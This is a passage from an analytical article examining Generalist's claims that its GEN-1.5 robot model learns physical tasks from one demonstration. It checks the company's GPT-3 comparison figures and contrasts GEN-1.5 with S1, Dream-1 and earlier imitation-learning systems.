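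Generalist defines mastery as reliability, speed and improvisation together, but further training may trade improvisation for predictability. If improvisation weakens with each gradient step, the training that makes a robot reliable in normal conditions could leave it less able to handle surprises. GEN-1's behavior suggests that the loss is not total. While sorting car parts, it could recover a washer that had slipped in its grip by setting it down and picking it up again, wedging it partly into its slot, or using the other hand. Generalist could measure the trade-off by fine-tuning copies of GEN-1.5 for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, testing each in the same unexpected situations, and counting how often its improvisations helped or did harm.

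## Comparison with GPT-3 and with other robot systems

Generalist compares GEN-1.5 with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could attempt a new language task after reading a few examples in its prompt. The company says GPT-3 averaged roughly 45% accuracy with one example and up to about 65% with around 100, "across a broad suite of language tasks". The two models look much alike on these figures, since GPT-3 gained about 20 percentage points and GEN-1.5 gained about 24, going from 59% to 83%.

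But 45% and 65% are not GPT-3's averages over a broad suite of tasks. They fit its scores on a single word puzzle.

### Where the 45% and 65% come from

For this puzzle, Brown and colleagues put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, and GPT-3 had to recover the original, such as "robot" from "r!o.b/o t". It got 45.4% of the words right with one example in its prompt and 67.2% with 100. A graph near the start of the GPT-3 paper plots accuracy on this puzzle against the number of examples. The next graph shows averages over 42 benchmarks, so Generalist may have taken its percentages from the first graph and its description from the second.

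Brown and colleagues also list GPT-3's score on each benchmark. Averaging the 41 scores that they label as accuracies gives different figures:

| | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, removing symbols from words | 8% | 45% | 67% |
| GPT-3, average of 41 benchmarks | 42% | 51% | 57% |
| GPT-3 according to Generalist | not given | roughly 45% | up to about 65% |

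The missing 42nd benchmark could change these averages by little more than a point. The number of examples also points to the word puzzle, since only six of the 41 benchmarks, including the symbol puzzle, used 100 examples. The other 35 used between 7 and 70.

On a broad suite of tasks, GPT-3 did better with one example than Generalist's figure suggests, and further examples added 6 points, not 20. The mistake doesn't affect GEN-1.5's results, but it makes the two models' gains look more alike than they were. Li repeats the 45% and 65% as averages.

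### Why the percentages are not on one scale

Brown and colleagues raised GPT-3's scores by putting more examples in the prompt, whereas GEN-1.5's rise to 83% came from ten gradient steps. The matching experiment would have been to fine-tune GPT-3 on each task, which they left for future work.

GPT-3's one-example prompts also normally included a description of the task in words. Generalist describes inserting a demonstration and doesn't mention an accompanying instruction.

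Guessing is another difference. Many of GPT-3's benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model that understands nothing still scores well above zero. One way to allow for this is to work out how much of the distance between guessing and a perfect score the model covered:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (100% − chance)

Applied to three of GPT-3's scores with one example, the formula changes their order:

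| Task | Score from guessing | GPT-3's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence implies another | 50% | 70% | 41% |
| Choosing the matching word pair in a college entrance test | 20% | 59% | 49% |
| Removing symbols from words | about 0% | 45% | 45% |

A robot that moves its arms at random will almost never open a jar, so GEN-1.5's 59% is more comparable to the symbol puzzle's 45% than to the 70% in the first row. Even so, the 59% and the 45% can't be ranked, because there is no reason to assume that opening a jar and unscrambling a word are equally hard.

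An average also depends on which tasks go into it. With one example, GPT-3 averaged 41% on ten arithmetic tasks and 20% on five word puzzles. More puzzles and fewer reading questions would have lowered its overall average. Brown and colleagues warn that their 42-benchmark average isn't "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself".

GPT-3's scores with one example ranged from under 1% on reversing the letters of a word to 99.6% on adding two-digit numbers, with a standard deviation of about 28 points. If Generalist's ±10% also describes differences between tasks, its ten tasks were much more alike in difficulty for GEN-1.5 than the language benchmarks were for GPT-3. That is a reason to be careful with the comparison, because Generalist's case for a GPT-3-like advance rests mainly on the range of tasks the model can do. The company acknowledges that earlier language models had sometimes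 shown the same ability, but says GPT-3 stood out because it worked on so many tasks.

### What the GPT-3 experiments measured

The GPT-3 paper is a useful model for how to test prompting because it also measured performance with no examples. GPT-3 scored 8% on the symbol puzzle without an example and 45% with one, so most of the later score came from the example. Brown and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-3 learned such puzzles from its prompt, since the tasks were too artificial to appear often in its training text.

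On some tasks in the same measurements, a single example lowered accuracy. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 76.2% with no examples to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with fifteen. A demonstration could also make a robot perform worse, for instance by showing an awkward way of holding a jar that the robot would otherwise have opened easily.

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes. Given one example of the symbol puzzle, a model with 13 billion weights scored 6.6%, while the full GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 45.4%. Generalist says one-shot learning has "emerged at scale" in GEN-1.5, but its announcement gives a one-shot average for only one model. Testing smaller versions of GEN-1.5 on the same ten tasks would show whether size matters in the same way for robots.

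The GPT-3 researchers also checked whether test questions appeared in the training text. They searched for 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17, too few for memorised answers to explain GPT-3's score. For the main benchmarks, they removed questions that shared long strings of words with the training data and compared the scores on the remaining questions with the original scores. Generalist would find this harder because two recordings of someone opening a jar never match exactly, so someone would have to decide how similar recordings must be to count as a match.

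Even with these checks, Brown and colleagues didn't claim to know whether GPT-3 learns a task from scratch or recognises a pattern from its training. They intended terms such as "one-shot" to be neutral on this question, so Generalist's use of "one-shot" doesn't show whether GEN-1.5 learns a task from the demonstration or recognises it from training.

### The claim to be first

Generalist says GEN-1.5 is the first model it knows of in which one-shot and few-shot learning of physical skills "have emerged at scale". It also says GEN-1.5 is the first model it knows of that can learn "a wide range of dexterous closed-loop physical tasks" from one or a few demonstrations.

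For the 59% result, the two claims combine five conditions:

1. The model receives one demonstration.
2. Its weights don't change.
3. It can learn a broad range of tasks.
4. The tasks need dexterity and constant correction during contact with objects.
5. Nobody trained the model to learn from demonstrations in this way.

Robots had met the first condition long before GEN-1.5. One of Generalist's examples is MIT's 1970 Copy Demo, in which a robot looked at a structure of blocks and built a copy. The company argues that later systems handled only limited variations of a task, or worked only with particular objects, types of task or sensors.

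Learning from a demonstration without weight updates also has precedents. In the 2017 study by Finn and colleagues, one simulated robot did this by taking the demonstration as input. But it only pushed objects, and the researchers had trained it to learn from demonstrations.

ICRT, the model in *In-Context Imitation Learning* (2024), came closer. Its prompts were recordings of a robot's sensor readings and movements, much like GEN-1.5's, and a real robot arm then did the new task with objects arranged in ways it hadn't seen. But its developers trained it to do this, so it doesn't meet the fifth condition.

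Paxton describes two systems from Edward Johns's research group. The group trained Instant Policy in simulation, and users could specify many pick-and-place tasks with a demonstration. Paxton considers its range of tasks somewhat limited. In a later project, published in *Science Robotics*, the group taught a robot a thousand tasks in a day with one demonstration each. The method breaks each task into parts, following a structure the researchers designed.

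The thousand tasks are a problem for Generalist's second claim, which doesn't include the condition about training. If "a wide range" refers to the number of tasks, a thousand is a far wider range than ten. Generalist could reply that many of the thousand are variations on a few kinds of movement, or that they need less dexterity than handling a zip or a jar lid. To settle this, someone would have to compare the two sets task by task.

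Two research groups published closely related work in the months before GEN-1.5. Patel and colleagues prompted robots with single recordings from handheld grippers, and Jiang and colleagues used a video of a person. Both groups trained their models to follow such prompts, and Jiang's RoboTTT also changes some of its weights while it works.

| System | Conditions it clearly fails |
|---|---|
| Finn and colleagues, demonstration as input (2017) | Broad range, not trained for it |
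| ICRT (2024) | Not trained for it |
| Instant Policy | Broad range, not trained for it |
| A thousand tasks in a day | Not designed for it |
| Patel and colleagues (2026) | Not trained for it |
| RoboTTT (2026) | Weights unchanged, not trained for it |

The fifth condition is the only one that all six systems fail, so the claim depends mostly on it. It has a partial precedent outside dedicated robot models. Language models trained on text can complete simple robot motions by continuing lists of numbers that represent positions over time, without being trained to do so. They don't meet the fourth condition, because continuing such a list is much easier than handling a stuck zip using cameras and other sensors.

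Generalist's first claim is therefore better supported than its second. None of the systems above learned to follow physical demonstrations as a by-product of ordinary robot pretraining. The evidence that GEN-1.5 did is the company's description of its own training.

The fifth condition matters very little to someone using the robot, because a jar lid comes off the same way whether or not the developers deliberately trained the model for prompting. It matters more to researchers, because an ability that appears without special training may keep improving as companies add more ordinary data.

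### Skild AI's S1

Skild AI announced S1 in August 2026, the same month as GEN-1.5, and trained it from the start to follow demonstrations. S1 meets the first two conditions and clearly fails the fifth.

S1's tasks are much longer than GEN-1.5's. In four examples, the robot pots a plant, cooks pancakes, makes pour-over coffee and assembles a kit, working from one visual demonstration of each task. The tasks take up to ten minutes and include dozens of steps. According to Skild, the training data included none of the four tasks and lacked some of the movements, such as flipping a pancake.

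According to Skild's timeline for the plant, the team started recording at 9:16 one evening and had the video by 9:22, and the robot began work at 9:27. GEN-1.5 can start sooner, but a demonstration lasting several minutes wouldn't fit in its context window.

The company measured how far the scene can differ from the demonstration before S1 fails, a kind of robustness test that would also suit GEN-1.5. Success held up when the testers moved the objects by up to 30 cm and turned them by up to 45 degrees, and when they replaced the objects with different ones that served the same purpose. It dropped significantly only when the new positions forced the robot to do half of its movements with the other arm.

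S1's 66% success rate on unseen tasks is for individual steps, with human help after failures, so it doesn't measure how often the robot would finish potting a plant by itself. If each step succeeded 66% of the time and failures were independent, the robot would complete five steps in a row in only 13% of attempts, and two dozen almost never. The long videos are still possible because S1 often retries after a mistake and some steps are easier than others.

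### Dream Labs' Dream-1

By October 2026, another company was offering a robot model that needs no demonstration. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduced Dream-1, which takes typed instructions such as "Fold the green placemat in half". Its main advance is controlling robots it never trained on, as long as they have two arms with simple pincer grippers. One was the PR2, a research robot released 18 years earlier.

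GEN-1.5 and Dream-1 deal with different parts of the same problem. A GEN-1.5 user shows the robot a new task, while a Dream-1 user connects a new robot and describes the task in words.

Dream Labs saw an early sign of this in February 2026 with a model called DreamZero. After training on 30 minutes of data from an unfamiliar robot, DreamZero could use that robot for tasks it had never seen. GEN-1.5 learns one task from five minutes of demonstrations, so ten tasks would need about 50 minutes. For a robot with many different jobs, it could be more efficient for the model to learn the robot's body once, if the results were equally reliable.

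Dream Labs' announcement of Dream-1 includes clips from 27 simulated robots and many real ones, but the company describes the simulated clips as "picked", so they can't show how often the model succeeds. Dream Labs also opened a public API, with prices starting at $3 an hour, so anyone with a suitable robot can measure how often Dream-1 succeeds, whereas GEN-1.5 has a waitlist.

### Why the robot results can't be ranked

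Several of these systems have success rates fairly close to GEN-1.5's 59%, but each rate measures something different:

| System | Success rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5 | 59% | Ten short tasks on a real robot, with no published definition of success |
| S1 | 66% | Single steps of unseen tasks, with human help after failures |
| RoboTTT | 60% | Ten attempts to assemble a circuit in a new configuration |
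| Patel and colleagues | 79% | 75 attempts at three sweater folds that the robot had trained on |
| Xu and colleagues | 63% | Simulated tasks, with one demonstration each |

A better robot can have a lower average if it is tested on harder tasks. Suppose robot A opens jars 80% of the time and unzips pouches 40% of the time, while robot B is better at both, with rates of 90% and 50%. A averages 76% if its developers test it on nine jars and one pouch, while B averages 58% if its developers choose two jars and eight pouches.

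A fair comparison would test every model on the same robot, with the same objects, demonstrations and scoring rule. The choice of tasks would still favour some models. Demonstrations of up to 12 seconds would suit GEN-1.5 but leave out the long jobs that S1 was built for, and ten-minute jobs would exclude GEN-1.5. Testers could use both short and long tasks and report the results separately. They would also need the developers' cooperation, because a robot model often has to be adapted to a particular arm and set of cameras before it works.

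### How researchers and investors reacted

Li reports that Ted Xiao, a researcher who had worked on Gemini Robotics at Google DeepMind, called learning a task from a single demonstration a "holy grail" that roboticists had pursued for years. Xiao considered GEN-1.5 the best result so far toward that goal, and the sudden jump in ability reminded him of using GPT-3 for the first time. Jim Fan of Nvidia was more guarded, because so much depends on how familiar the tasks were.

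Paxton's article of 28 August also has a "GPT moment" in its title, but Paxton defines it as the point when somebody without a robotics PhD can teach a robot to solve their own problems. A 59% success rate doesn't rule that out, though relying on such a robot every day would be frustrating.

Paxton also argues that four models together have shown "conclusively" that in-context learning can scale to general robot manipulation. The four are GEN-1.5, S1, and models from the startup Rhoda and Ant Group's robotics team. For GEN-1.5, this claim goes beyond the published evidence, which is one average over ten tasks. Skild has more direct evidence on scaling, because it compared the success rates of versions of its model trained on between 1,000 and 100,000 hours of data.

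Other writers place robotics at different points in the history of language models. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the "GPT-3 moment" for robotics to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language and image model that it had trained to produce robot actions directly. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* puts the field at an earlier stage, noting that robots still struggle with simple jobs such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables. Skild thinks robotics had until now been stuck in the era of BERT, a 2018 language model that needed fine-tuning for each new use. Lee's comparison is based on GPT-3's ability to do many tasks with one model, while Skild's is based on its ability to learn from a prompt.

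Investors had backed Generalist before GEN-1.5 came out. Li says Radical Ventures led the $400 million round of June 2026 and that Nvidia, Fan's employer, also took part. Any praise from either firm comes from a part-owner. Boldstart, an early investor, said it invested more because of the company's handheld recording devices and the data they produce than because of any particular robot.

That data would be hard for a rival to copy. Li cites an estimate by Ding Yan, joint chief technology officer of the Chinese company 鹿明机器人, that building the recording equipment alone would take four to six months. Collecting 270,000 hours, as much as Generalist had for GEN-0, would then take at least 1,000 people most of a year. Another company might therefore need well over a year to find out whether one-shot learning also emerges in its own model without special training.
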